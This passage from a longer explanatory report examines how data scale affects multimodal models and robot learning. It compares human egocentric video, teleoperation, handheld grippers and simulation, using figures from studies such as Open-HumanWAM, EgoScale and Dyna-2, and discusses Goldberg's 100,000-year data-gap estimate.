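The main difference is what the models had to predict. Wu and colleagues counted errors only on text, so their models learned to use a picture to predict the words around it. Tong and colleagues' models also had to predict the picture, including details no caption would mention. Wu and colleagues also used no video. Their model-size exponent for language was different, at about 0.65, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the studies' methods and not from vision itself. In Wu and colleagues' study, vision and language needed nearly the same balance of model size and data.

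*Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports a result between these two. It found an even split for both text and images in 268 experiments on models that learned to predict text, images and sound.

| Study | What the models predict | Language: size / data | Vision: size / data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, standard models | Text and images | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.37 / 0.63 |
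| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Text and images | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.36 / 0.64 |
| Wu and colleagues | Text only | 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.62–0.69 / 0.31–0.38 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Text, images and sound | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

So predicting images is not enough by itself to make vision require a lot of data. The encoding may also matter, since Khandelwal and colleagues turned image patches into a fixed vocabulary of about 131,000 symbols, while Tong and colleagues used lists of continuous numbers. *Meta-Scaling Laws (2026)* cites earlier work that found nearly the same exponents for images, video and captioned images. The 51-fold figure comes from one recipe, and any forecast that uses it depends on that recipe.

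The studies' results also conflict on whether pictures help or hinder language. Wu and colleagues added image tokens equal to 30 per cent of the text and found that the model needed about 10 per cent less computing on text to predict it equally well. Total computing, including the images, still rose by 17 per cent. Their largest model also did better at mazes and maps described only in words, scoring 41 per cent on a spatial reasoning test against 36 per cent for the text-only model. The text-only model had scored 40 per cent slightly earlier in its training, so the gain may be smaller than it looks.

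Khandelwal and colleagues instead found that images interfered with learning from text. They calculated that in a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images would cancel out the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion (2026)* reports that mixing in images from the start preserves a model's language ability better than adding them later, but leaves its vision somewhat weaker.

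The most important result for rare skills may be that repeating the same images soon stops helping. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a second pass over the same images was worth 63 per cent as much as new ones, a third pass 23 per cent and a fifth only 3 per cent. No amount of repetition made a set of images worth more than a new set about twice its size. Earlier research had found that models could train on the same text about four times with little loss. The limit on images may be partly due to the mixture-of-experts design, which seems to suffer more from repetition, and nobody has yet tested whether the limit applies to long films. If it does, a company with 1,000 hours of film of an unusual repair could get at most the value of about 2,000 hours from it, however many chips it had, and would then have to film more repairs.

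## Learning physical skills from recordings of people

Suppose the company does film more repairs, with a camera on each plumber's head. Roboticists call this egocentric video, because it shows a task from the viewpoint of the person doing it. Plumbers can record it during their ordinary work, which makes it much easier to collect than recordings of a robot under remote control. But it doesn't contain the commands that would make a robot do the same repair.

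### What a head camera misses

An action label is a record of the movement or command that goes with each moment of a video. When a person steers a robot, a computer logs every command, so nobody has to add the labels later. A camera worn on a plumber's head records only pictures, so someone has to work out afterwards how the plumber's hands moved.

Pictures also contain very little information about force. A plumber's hand resting on a nut looks much like one straining to turn it, at least until the nut moves, although the plumber can feel the difference.

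The robot also has a different body, or embodiment. A plumber can hold a washer between thumb and finger while the other fingers steady the pipe. Many robots have grippers with two fingers and would have to do the job some other way.

### Turning film into robot movements

In November, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) published a complete version of the usual remedy, along with the data, in *Open-HumanWAM*. They started with 104,289 hours of first-person video from five collections. About 90,000 hours came from the internet, and the rest came from datasets made for training robots.

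The next step is to estimate where the hands and the camera were. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ego4WAM*, process their own recordings with one program that works out the camera's path from the changing view, another that finds the hands in each frame, and a third that estimates the positions of the finger joints in three dimensions. The camera's path matters because people move their heads. If a plumber looks left while holding a wrench still, the wrench moves to the right in the picture, and a robot copying that movement would swing its arm when it should hold it still.

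The estimates are often wrong, so *Open-HumanWAM* discarded footage in which the hands were out of view or their estimated positions jumped about, and cut long stretches in which the hands were idle. After this filtering and some further selection, exactly 50,000 hours remained, in 35.9 million clips of about five seconds each. It kept 98 per cent of one collection but only 45 per cent of the internet videos. Hours of raw footage are therefore an imprecise measure of usable data, and a company with a million hours may be able to use far fewer.

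The team then reduced each hand to eight numbers: three for the position of the wrist, four for its orientation, and one for how far a gripper in its place would be open. That last number, g, comes from the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

If fingertips 2 centimetres apart count as closed and 12 centimetres apart as fully open, a gap of 7 centimetres gives g = 0.5. This value doesn't record the other three fingers or how much force the hand applies. A plumber's fingertips are 3 centimetres apart on a 3-centimetre nut however hard the plumber squeezes, so g stays the same.

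The five collections described wrist positions in different ways, for example with axes pointing in different directions. The team tested the effect of converting everything to one convention, using the same 1,000 hours of film from four of the collections. The conversion raised a robot's success rate in scenes with new backgrounds from 43.2 to 52.2 per cent. This 9-point gain was more than half the gain of about 16 points from using ten times more film in a similar set-up.

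For pretraining, the team took a model that could already generate video and trained it to predict both the next second or so of video and the hand movements in it. Roboticists call this kind of model a world-action model. In post-training, the model learned to control a simulated two-armed robot from 50 demonstrations of each of 50 tasks, such as stacking objects or passing them from one hand to the other.

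### What more film buys

Most large studies have found that robots improve with more video, although *Open-HumanWAM* cites two that found small or inconsistent benefits. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (February 2026) reported results for models trained on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video. They post-trained each model on up to 100 demonstrations of each task, then tested it on a physical robot whose hands had 22 movable joints. The five tasks were hard, and included separating a single card from a deck and moving liquid between tubes with a syringe.

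The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000. A score of 1 means a finished task, and the robot got partial credit for steps along the way, such as 0.1 for picking up the syringe. The models also got better at predicting people's hand movements in film they had not trained on. Their error followed this formula almost exactly:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

Zheng and colleagues define D as hours of video, but the formula would then give a negative error beyond about 3,000 hours, so D must be in thousands of hours. Doubling the hours of video lowers the error by about 0.002.

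*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, June 2026), an earlier study by much the same group as *Open-HumanWAM*, found the same pattern in predictions of a robot's movements. The researchers pretrained models on 100 to 5,000 hours of film, then post-trained them on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. As the amount of film increased, the error on 25 other tasks fell from 0.0234 to 0.0204. It roughly followed L = a − b ln(D), where L is the error, D is the hours of film, and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in film lowered the error by about 0.0018, or 8 per cent of its starting value.

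Lower prediction error is useful only if the robot also performs better. *Open-HumanWAM* measures how often a robot succeeds in simulation after training on 100 to 50,000 hours of video. The video improved success in unfamiliar scenes but made almost no difference when the scene looked as it had in the demonstrations. In those familiar scenes, the robot succeeded 87.9 per cent of the time without the video and between 87.4 and 89.0 per cent with it.

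| Hours of film | Success with new backgrounds | Success with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 | 73.2% | 42.9% |

The last tenfold increase added nearly 11 points in both tests, so the gains show no sign of levelling off. The team also tried four tasks on a physical robot, including folding a towel and putting things in a drawer. When the tablecloth or lighting changed, the robot succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts with the video pretraining and in one of 40 without it.

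The largest experiment comes from Dyna Robotics, which announced a model called Dyna-2 in August. The company trained versions of the model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours of video (a million hours is 500 person-years at 2,000 hours a year). It then post-trained each version on at most ten hours of robot data per task. The average score on 14 tasks rose with the amount of video, from 20 per cent to 28, 45 and then 53 per cent.

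Dyna Robotics (2026) says in its press release that performance "improves smoothly and predictably with every added hour of human data", but progress varied widely between tasks. The robotics newsletter topicqueue reports in *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* that the robot never managed to turn the key of a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of video, then scored 90 per cent with a million. If all 14 tasks count equally, that one task accounts for more than six of the eight points that the average score gained between 100,000 and a million hours. The other 13 tasks improved by only about two points on average.

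Sudden jumps like this make it hard to predict when a particular skill will emerge, even if the average rises steadily. topicqueue also points out that Dyna designed, ran and scored the tests itself and has not released the model. Much of the news coverage led with a rise from 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent, a result from a single manufacturing task.

### What the next gain would take

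The *Open-HumanWAM* results roughly fit a log-linear formula, in which S is the success rate and H is hours of film:

S = a + b log₁₀(H)

Each tenfold increase in film adds b points to the success rate. In the test that varied everything, success rose by 21.4 points between 100 and 50,000 hours, or 2.7 tenfold increases, so b is about 8. The table extends that trend by two more tenfold increases.

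| Hours of usable film | Success | Film to add | Working time to record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 43% | – | – |
| 500,000 | 51% | 450,000 hours | 225 person-years |
| 5,000,000 | 59% | 4.5 million hours | 2,250 person-years |

The second gain is no larger than the first but takes ten times as much filming. If the team again kept less than half of its footage, people would have to film for about twice as long. Processing would not cause delays, since computers would process all 5 million hours in about two weeks at one frame a second and the pace assumed earlier for DeepSeek's training run.

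The line would not reach 100 per cent until about 800 billion hours, so filming alone would not make this robot reliable unless the line became steeper. A better training method could help much more. In another of the team's tests, a model pretrained on only 1,000 hours succeeded 28.6 per cent of the time when everything varied. A similar model reached 54.1 per cent after the team altered the colours and brightness of the robot images during post-training. Without this change, 50,000 hours of film got the team only 42.9 per cent. Part of what the robot learned from the film may therefore have been to ignore the lighting, which a developer can teach it by using image-editing software.

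Text pretraining also has diminishing returns. Over a limited range, its usual curve, L = E + B/D^β, nearly matches the straight lines in *EgoScale* and *HumanScale*. If D counts multiples of the smallest data set, 1/D^β is close to 1 − β ln(D), which is linear in ln(D), while β ln(D) is small. Error may well follow the same kind of curve for video and text.

The steepness is harder to compare. In Dyna's fitted curve, the error in predicting a robot's movements falls by about 15 per cent with each tenfold increase in video, while the removable error in the imaginary pipe-fitting table fell by half. But Dyna's formula has no floor, so its error may include some that is impossible to remove.

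Recordings of physical skills differ from text in where the next tenfold increase in data would come from. For years, developers could get more text by collecting what people had already written, but someone who wants ten times more video of plumbing has to find plumbers to wear cameras.

### How fast the supply is growing

People are now recording first-person video much faster than they were a few years ago. Ego4D, from 2022, has 3,670 hours from 931 people, according to a list of datasets in *HumanScale*. In 2026 the company Build AI released 100,405 hours from 14,228 factory workers wearing cameras on their glasses, which is about seven hours, or roughly one shift, per worker. The highest count of all public robot recordings is about 20,000 hours.

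Most of the video in *Open-HumanWAM* comes from HumanNet, which has a million hours, more than 800,000 of them egocentric. HumanNet's makers found the videos on the web, so it is partly a supply that others can exhaust, like text. Dyna Robotics got its video from data partners and its own recordings, according to topicqueue. The company is aiming for 10 million hours.

Filming on that scale seems feasible. If 5,000 people wore cameras for a working year of 2,000 hours, they would record 10 million hours. Filtering like that in *Open-HumanWAM* would leave nearly 5 million, about what the second gain in the table requires. Build AI has already recruited almost three times as many people, though for a single shift. Equipment is also unlikely to be an obstacle, since topicqueue describes an open design for a head-mounted camera with parts costing less than $200.

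Such totals are a poor measure of how many different situations the recordings cover. A hundred thousand hours of factory recordings may not include a single leaking valve, and a rare plumbing repair may come up only a few times a year no matter how many plumbers wear cameras.

### Which film to collect

More video of the same valve soon adds little, so each extra hour should help more if the collection keeps expanding to new tasks and scenes. That would make the scaling curve steeper.

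*Open-HumanWAM* tested this with two series of videos from a single collection. The first began with 100 hours covering 62 tasks in 222 scenes and added tasks and scenes as it grew. The second covered 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes from the start and added only more video of them. With new backgrounds, each tenfold increase in video raised the robot's success rate by 4.7 percentage points more in the first series than in the second.

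Both series ended with the same 5,000 hours of film, so the steeper line must have started lower, by about 8 points at 100 hours. The experiment supports filming 2,288 tasks for less than three minutes each, rather than 62 tasks for an hour and a half each, when only 100 hours can be filmed. It does not test whether variety would still make the curve steeper at a million hours.

Sun and colleagues found that training film can also be too varied. They started with 1,000 hours of film covering the 500 most common tasks in their collection. Adding more film of the same tasks, up to 4,000 hours, raised a simulated robot's success on long tasks from 12.0 to 16.2 per cent. Adding rarer tasks instead, up to 6,000 of them, produced the same improvement but took 12,000 hours and made the robot worse at precise work.

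The studies may disagree because they varied different things. *Open-HumanWAM* added scenes along with tasks and tested the robot against new backgrounds, where experience of many rooms should help. Sun and colleagues added tasks, and precise work may depend more on practice at common movements. A plumbing company would probably do best to film its everyday jobs in as many kitchens as it could before looking for unusual jobs.

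### Film without action labels

Much existing video is too blurred, shaky or badly framed for a program to recover the hand movements. Sun and colleagues have about 120,000 hours of video without reliable labels and used 12,000 hours with reliable labels. A world-action model can still learn from the unlabelled video by predicting what happens next in the picture.

It is unclear how much a model gains from learning to predict video. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a model pretrained only to predict video, using 1,000 hours of footage, later succeeded in 13.0 per cent of attempts with new backgrounds, and longer pretraining didn't help. When the team added hand-movement data for about half the footage, success rose to 34.8 per cent.

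Sun and colleagues gained much more from video alone. Pretraining on 15,000 hours of unlabelled video raised their robot's average success on a set of simulated tasks from 3.2 to 9.5 per cent. Training on the 12,000 labelled hours and some robot data gave only 6.4 per cent, and doing both in turn gave 10.8. Dyna also saw a large benefit. When it added 50,000 hours of unlabelled video to its 50,000 labelled hours, the error in predicting a robot's movements fell by almost two thirds. Predictions of people's movements did not improve, so the extra video seems to have helped the model apply what it knew to a different body.

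The *Open-HumanWAM* test used far less video than the other two, which may explain part of the disagreement. The models also differ in how they connect predicted video to movement. When Sun and colleagues had their model use its own predicted video while choosing movements, its success rate rose again, from 9.5 to 14.4 per cent.

*JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from a research group at the Chinese retailer JD, describes another approach, in which a model creates its own labels. One network compresses the difference between two successive frames into a short code. A second network must reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The earlier frame already shows the scene, so the code is most useful if it describes what moved.

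A hand and a gripper that push a cup the same way can get similar codes, so a model can learn from both together. *DreamDojo* (2026) applies this idea to 44,000 hours of egocentric video to train a model that predicts how a scene will change when a robot acts. The codes describe changes such as "the cup moved left" rather than motor commands, and the model still needed post-training on a small amount of data from the robot.

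### What still takes a robot

For pretraining, video of people can be better than recordings of robots. *HumanScale* compares up to 5,000 hours of each, with the same model and the same post-training. On tasks that appeared in post-training, the two kinds of data worked about equally well. On other tasks, the error after pretraining on robot recordings stayed near 0.025 however many hours were used, while the error after 5,000 hours of human video was 0.0204, about 20 per cent lower.

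Some of the difference arises because people get more done in an hour than remotely controlled robots do. A hundred hours of film contained about 45,000 separate movement sequences, compared with about 8,000 in a hundred hours of robot recordings. The researchers also kept the test tasks out of the robot recordings, while film of everyday life is so varied that it probably includes some similar tasks. That variety is a real advantage of film, but it means the comparison partly reflects the range of tasks each source covers.

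In the study, a robot pretrained on film succeeded 90 per cent of the time with unfamiliar objects, while a robot pretrained on neither film nor robot recordings never succeeded. This result does not show that film is better than robot recordings. *Open-HumanWAM* does compare the two in simulation, where the success rate with new backgrounds was 48.2 per cent after pretraining on 1,000 hours of film and 45.6 per cent after 5,000 hours of robot recordings.

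After pretraining, the robot still has to learn to move its own body. Pretraining on video reduces the number of demonstrations this takes. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a robot pretrained on 5,000 hours of video and given five demonstrations per task did better against new backgrounds than a robot given 50 demonstrations and no video.

Sun and colleagues looked for the point at which robot data become too scarce. They taught a physical robot to fold cloth, using 500 human demonstrations recorded with a camera angle and surroundings that matched the robot's. When they added 100 robot demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts in familiar conditions, but with only 20 it could not fold the cloth. After training first on a broad range of video and about 90 hours of other robot work, it again succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts with only 20 robot demonstrations. The success rates in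 these tests are all multiples of ten, so the number of attempts was probably small.

For *EgoScale*, researchers recorded 50 hours of people and 4 hours of a robot doing the same kinds of tabletop tasks, with the cameras arranged the same way. A model trained on 20,000 hours of general film and then on these matched recordings could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with a success rate of 88 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for unscrewing bottle caps. Models trained on only the general film or only the matched recordings failed.

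Robot data can also make film of people more useful. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a robot whose own recordings covered placing eggs in cartons, while only the film of people showed how to sort them by colour. The ability to learn from such film emerged as the robot recordings used in pretraining became more diverse. Physical Intelligence, the robotics company behind the work, found that adding film roughly doubled performance in four situations that appeared only in the film. Scale Labs reports that adding human data to robot data raised the share of steps completed successfully in unfamiliar scenes from 20 to 40 per cent on one task.

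The hardest test is zero-shot, meaning the robot gets no demonstrations of the task. *Open-HumanWAM* reports such a test, using a model pretrained on 14,600 hours of robot recordings and given a picture of the result it should produce. The model succeeded in 20.0 per cent of attempts across 20 tasks on a physical robot. With 45,900 hours of video of people added to the pretraining data, the rate rose to 30.5 per cent. Each task had only ten attempts, and results for individual tasks varied a lot. Success at lifting a block, for example, fell from 80 to 30 per cent with the added video.

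Film made up about three quarters of that training mixture. When the team gave the model equal amounts of human and robot data in each round of training, success rose from 19 to 27 per cent on the ten harder tasks but fell from 42 to 31 per cent on the ten easier ones, so the average hardly changed. One of the harder tasks was plugging a cable into a power strip, which people do partly by feel. The robot failed all ten attempts with each of four versions of the model.

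## Collecting demonstrations on robots and in simulation

Whether a cable slides into a socket depends partly on how hard someone pushes it, and video doesn't record that force. When a person steers a robot through the task, the robot can record the force because it has force sensors and logs the load on its motors.

### What an hour of teleoperation contains

*AIRoA MoMa* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the larger teleoperation projects, with 56 Toyota robots at eight sites. Each robot has a wheeled base and one arm on a lift, with a gripper at the end of the arm. The operator moves a control arm whose joints match the robot's one for one, and the robot's arm copies the angle of each joint. A game controller drives the wheels, head and gripper.

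The recording pairs, ten times a second, pictures from two cameras and the robot's joint positions with the movement the operator commanded. A wrist sensor measures push and twist 100 times a second, and each motor logs its torque, current and temperature. If the robot tightened a pipe joint, the recorded torque would rise as the nut stopped turning. But the model that Takanami and colleagues trained used only the pictures and joint positions, so their results don't show how much the force data would help.

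The commands need hardly any translation, because they come from the same kind of robot that will carry them out. Nobody has to estimate where a person's hand was or convert the movements of five fingers into those of a gripper. But individual robots differ slightly, and the team had to correct small errors in the robots' joint sensors that had made trained models drift.

Every hour of teleoperation data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a person's. Operators also tend to be clumsy. Potter notes that they often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the data is useful for training.

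Takanami and colleagues recorded 80,809 hours of demonstrations, of which about 38,000 covered the 75 tasks they chose to keep. After checks for delays, sudden jumps, odd durations and damaged video, 15,952 hours remained for training, or about one hour for every five recorded. The public release, which has stricter standards, contains 5,025 hours.

The benefit of those 15,952 hours is unclear. The team started with a robot model that Physical Intelligence had already trained, trained it further on the extra data, and then fine-tuned it on five jobs such as operating a microwave. The robot succeeded in 60 of 70 attempts at short steps. A version without the extra data succeeded in 35 of 42, nearly the same rate, but it received four times as many fine-tuning updates. The extra hours may have reduced the fine-tuning needed, though the comparison wasn't designed to test that.

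### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the parcel-sorting company Ambi Robotics, made the best-known estimate of the shortage of robot data. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train leading models. Reading 300 words a minute without sleep for that long would cover about 21 trillion tokens, the size of a typical training set.

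Robots need video combined with movement commands, and Goldberg estimated that the largest teleoperated dataset held about one year of data. *PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, lists a similar 10,000 hours, or 1.1 years, for π0, a model from Physical Intelligence. Many people and robots working together had collected Goldberg's one year of data in less than a calendar year. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

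The calculation divides the data wanted by the rate of collection:

T = D / r

T is the waiting time in years, D is the number of years of recorded data wanted, and r is the number of years of data recorded per calendar year. Goldberg set D at 100,000 and r at about 1, but both numbers can be disputed.

The rate of data collection is easier to change, because many robots can work at the same time. A fleet of 100,000 robots working nonstop would record 100,000 years of data in one year. In the interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots*, Goldberg said that "every eight hours of work gives you just eight more hours of data", which is true of one robot and one operator.

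Such a fleet would record 876 million hours and need about 438,000 operators working 2,000 hours each. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) mentions a two-armed research robot that costs $30,000, so 100,000 of them would cost $3 billion. Wages at an assumed $15 an hour would add about $13 billion. A project this enormous would be hard to fund and organise, but it would not take thousands of years.

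Real fleets record far less per robot. Takanami and colleagues' 80,809 hours come to about 1,440 per robot, or 60 days of nonstop work. Zhang (2026) reports in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* that a Beijing training centre with more than 150 robots had delivered nearly 30,000 hours by September, which is at most 200 per robot. If each of the 100,000 robots recorded 1,440 hours a year, the fleet would need about six years.

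Collection is already faster than Goldberg assumed, mainly because companies now collect demonstrations without robots. The robotics company Generalist was adding 10,000 hours of data a week in November 2025, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. That is 59 years of data per year, which would cut Goldberg's wait from 100,000 years to about 1,700. Generalist's system can process recordings much faster than the company collects them. At 6.85 years of recordings a day, it could get through a year's collection in about nine days.

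### How much robot data exists

Much of the recent growth in demonstration data comes from devices that people wear or hold. One type, called UMI, is a robot's gripper with a handle. A person does a task with it while it records the gripper's view and movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of data from such devices. NVIDIA has a million hours of video with tracked head and hand movements, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026).

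| Collection | Hours | Years of nonstop recording | Who or what did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allshire and colleagues, public data | 3,553 | 0.4 | Steered robots |
| Physical Intelligence, π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 | Steered robots |
| Takanami and colleagues, all recordings | 80,809 | 9.2 | Steered robots |
| Xiaomi, pretraining data | 100,000 | 11 | People with handheld grippers |
| Ambi Robotics, January 2025 | 200,000 | 23 | Robots sorting parcels |
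| Generalist, April 2026 | 500,000 | 57 | People with wearable devices |
| NVIDIA | 1,000,000 | 114 | People wearing cameras |

The totals depend heavily on what counts as robot data. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites an estimate of about 500,000 hours for the world's high-quality robot data. Generalist alone reports that much, so the estimate must be based on a narrower definition. The same article reports that the company Riemann Dynamics aims to collect a million hours by the end of 2026.

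### Whether robots need 100,000 years of data

An hour of robot recordings contains far more data than an hour of reading. At 300 words a minute, a person reads about 24,000 tokens an hour. An hour of Takanami and colleagues' recordings has 72,000 pictures, or about 18 million tokens at 256 tokens per picture. At these rates, 100,000 years of reading contains as many tokens as about 130 years of robot recordings.

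That understates the gap, because consecutive images barely differ and the tasks repeat, while web text covers almost everything people write about. In the Toyota recordings, for example, one task, dealing with items that had fallen inside a shelf, takes up 2,222 of the 15,952 training hours.

Peng Pai, a co-founder of a Chinese robotics company, gives another example in 虎嗅网's *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), a report on an industry panel. A robot vehicle might learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres of empty road, but a lot from one plastic bag at a busy market junction, where its laser sensor and cameras may give conflicting readings on whether the bag is an obstacle. Peng thinks that many of the industry's data targets, such as a million hours, come from past experience or from converting language-model tokens into robot hours, and that nobody can yet verify or refute them.

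Goldberg expects robots to need much more data than language models, because physical work is more complex than text. The robotics researcher Eric Jang used to believe that home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (2026), he now thinks a model can learn general skills from other data and use a small amount of robot data to learn to control a particular machine. Jang estimates that developers now use millions of hours of first-person video, hundreds of thousands of hours from handheld grippers and tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation. For a polished demonstration, they add just a few hours of data from the robot they are showing.

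No experiment has shown whether a general-purpose robot needs 100,000 years of data or can learn from less. The number is based on how language models learned, and a robot could need more or less depending on its sample efficiency and how varied its experience is.

### The debate among roboticists

Goldberg accepts the "Bitter Lesson" of Rich Sutton, an AI researcher who argued that general methods of learning have overtaken methods built on human analysis. Goldberg believes that learning methods will eventually produce general-purpose robots too. For the next few years, he recommends combining them with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, in which separate modules use geometry and physics to plan each movement. Engineers can test and repair each module on its own.

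*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), in the same issue of *Science Robotics*, summarizes a debate that Goldberg moderated that May. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports the arguments. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued the case for data. Rus said that tasks like folding laundry are beyond models based on physical principles. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes, a behavior that engineers previously had to program.

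Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued for mathematical models. Billard pointed out that real-world data are scarce and that physical tasks vary endlessly. Kaelbling warned of systems that work "until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg wanted to combine mathematical models with training on data, because robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a model with some built-in physics could anticipate.

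Kaelbling worries about reliability, and large datasets have not yet removed that worry. Allshire and colleagues trained several models on 7,000 hours of teleoperation and tested them on three ordinary tasks. The best results were 74 per cent for throwing bottles into a bin and 2 per cent for turning mugs the right way up.

Their results also show that data are only part of the problem. Using the same 7,000 hours, they tried three ways of connecting the part of a model that interprets pictures and instructions to the part that chooses movements. Average success on the three jobs was 0, 4 and 33 per cent. The three versions differed in network design rather than in the built-in physics that Kaelbling's side wanted, but the results mean that a robot that fails after 7,000 hours may be failing for some reason other than a shortage of data.

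### Why simulation works better for walking than for gripping

A simulator could supply any number of hours of data without a physical robot. It adds up the forces on every part of a virtual robot, works out how each part moves over a tiny fraction of a second, and repeats. A single chip can run many virtual robots at once, faster than real time.

At a robotics conference in June, Yuke Zhu of NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin presented SONIC, a controller for a humanoid robot's whole body. 陈 (2026) reports in *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？* that the team converted more than 10,700 hours of recorded human movement to fit the robot's body, then had virtual robots practise copying it. Training took 9,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) and gave the controller the equivalent of thousands of years of experience. To fit each thousand years into that time, each chip would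 have to simulate about 970 hours of robot experience per hour. The controller now runs on a physical robot, the Unitree G1.

Goldberg agrees that simulation works well for walking, flying and even backflips. Handling objects is harder because it depends on small changes in contact and friction. The usual approximation for friction shows why:

F ≤ μN

The friction formula is F = μN, where F is the most sideways force a contact can hold before it slips, N is the force pressing the surfaces together, and μ is a number that depends on the surfaces. Suppose a robot holds a 400-gram glass of water between two fingers, so friction at the fingers has to support 3.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3.9 newtons. A robot that learns in simulation to press with 4.5 newtons never drops the virtual glass. But if the real glass is slightly wet and μ is 0.4, each finger must press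 with at least 4.9 newtons, so the glass slips.

A small position error can cause the same failure. Suppose each fingertip has a pad that pushes back with 20 newtons for every millimetre of compression. If the side of the real glass is a tenth of a millimetre further away than in the simulation, the finger presses with 2.5 newtons instead of 4.5, and the robot drops the glass.

A walking robot usually has more room for error. If each step pushes sideways with a force equal to a fifth of the robot's weight, its foot won't slip whether the floor's friction coefficient μ is 0.4 or 0.5. The robot can also correct a slight stumble with the next step.

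Developers often vary the friction at random during simulated training, so that the robot learns to cope with uncertainty. If the friction coefficient μ could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the robot would have to press with at least 6.5 newtons to hold every glass. That force is fine for a thick tumbler but might crush a paper cup.

These errors matter less for some kinds of handling. Ambi Robotics trained its machines in simulation to pick up parcels, and they worked well enough for customers to use more than 80 of them. The machines lift with suction cups, which avoids much of the trouble with fingers and friction.

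Simulation can also help researchers choose between models. Allshire and colleagues recorded 400 hours of people steering virtual robots through 20 tasks, and trained models on a mixture of these and recordings from real robots. A model's performance in simulation reliably predicted its performance on a real robot, which saves a lot of physical testing. But people still had to steer the virtual robots, so each hour of this data takes an hour of somebody's time.

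Zhu's team is trying to replace the hand-written physics with a model that has learned from video how things move. According to Chen, the movements this model generates are almost as useful for training as real recordings. If that held for gripping, it would remove most of the difficulty Goldberg describes. But the published version of the talk gives no test results to support this claim.

### Levine's case against substitutes

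Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, doubts that anything can replace data from real robots. His essay *Sporks of AGI* compares simulation, videos of people and handheld grippers to a spork, which can serve as a spoon or a fork but does neither job very well. He thinks data from these sources are useful as a supplement.

When a demonstration uses a substitute for the robot, such as a human hand, engineers have to decide how the substitute corresponds to the robot. If they represent the hand as a gripper, for example, the robot can learn only from the information that this representation keeps.

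Levine expects this to get worse as models improve. A stronger model can better distinguish film from robot recordings, so it can learn a separate way of acting for each and transfer less from one to the other. Engineers can hide the differences, but that also hides information the model could have used.

Levine later wrote that many readers had called the argument either obviously right or obviously wrong, in about equal numbers. One reader objected that real data is best by definition, and that the useful question is how much of it a robot needs. A tennis player, for example, can learn most of the game from drills and then move on to strong opponents.

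The best evidence on that question comes from GEN-1, a model that Generalist announced in April. The company pretrained it on half a million hours of data from people wearing low-cost devices, and no robot data. It then used about one hour of robot data for each task. Its success rate on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones averaged 99 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the company's previous model and 19 per cent for models without pretraining.

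The robot folded 200 boxes in a row without help. If that run was typical, the failure rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. It folded 86 T-shirts in a row, so on the same assumption the failure rate could be as high as about 3.5 per cent. Generalist chose and ran the tests itself, and the jobs are short and repetitive. The company acknowledges that some other tasks did not reach a 99 per cent success rate.

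Strictly speaking, this fits Levine's view, since the robot still needed some data of its own and improved through practice, though one hour of its own data is a very small share. His expectation about stronger models has less support so far. In Generalist's earlier tests, models with a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Physical Intelligence itself found that its model became able to learn from video of people as its robot data became more varied.

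Developers who want a robot for many different jobs still collect a lot of robot data. After pretraining on data from handheld grippers, Xiaomi (2026) used about 10,000 hours of further data. More than 7,200 of those hours came from its own robots, recorded in real homes on jobs such as tidying a sofa and putting away kitchenware. Takanami and colleagues point out that another reason to use the whole robot is that a handheld gripper records only the hand. It can't show a robot how to roll backwards while pulling a door open.

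### Robots that collect data while they work

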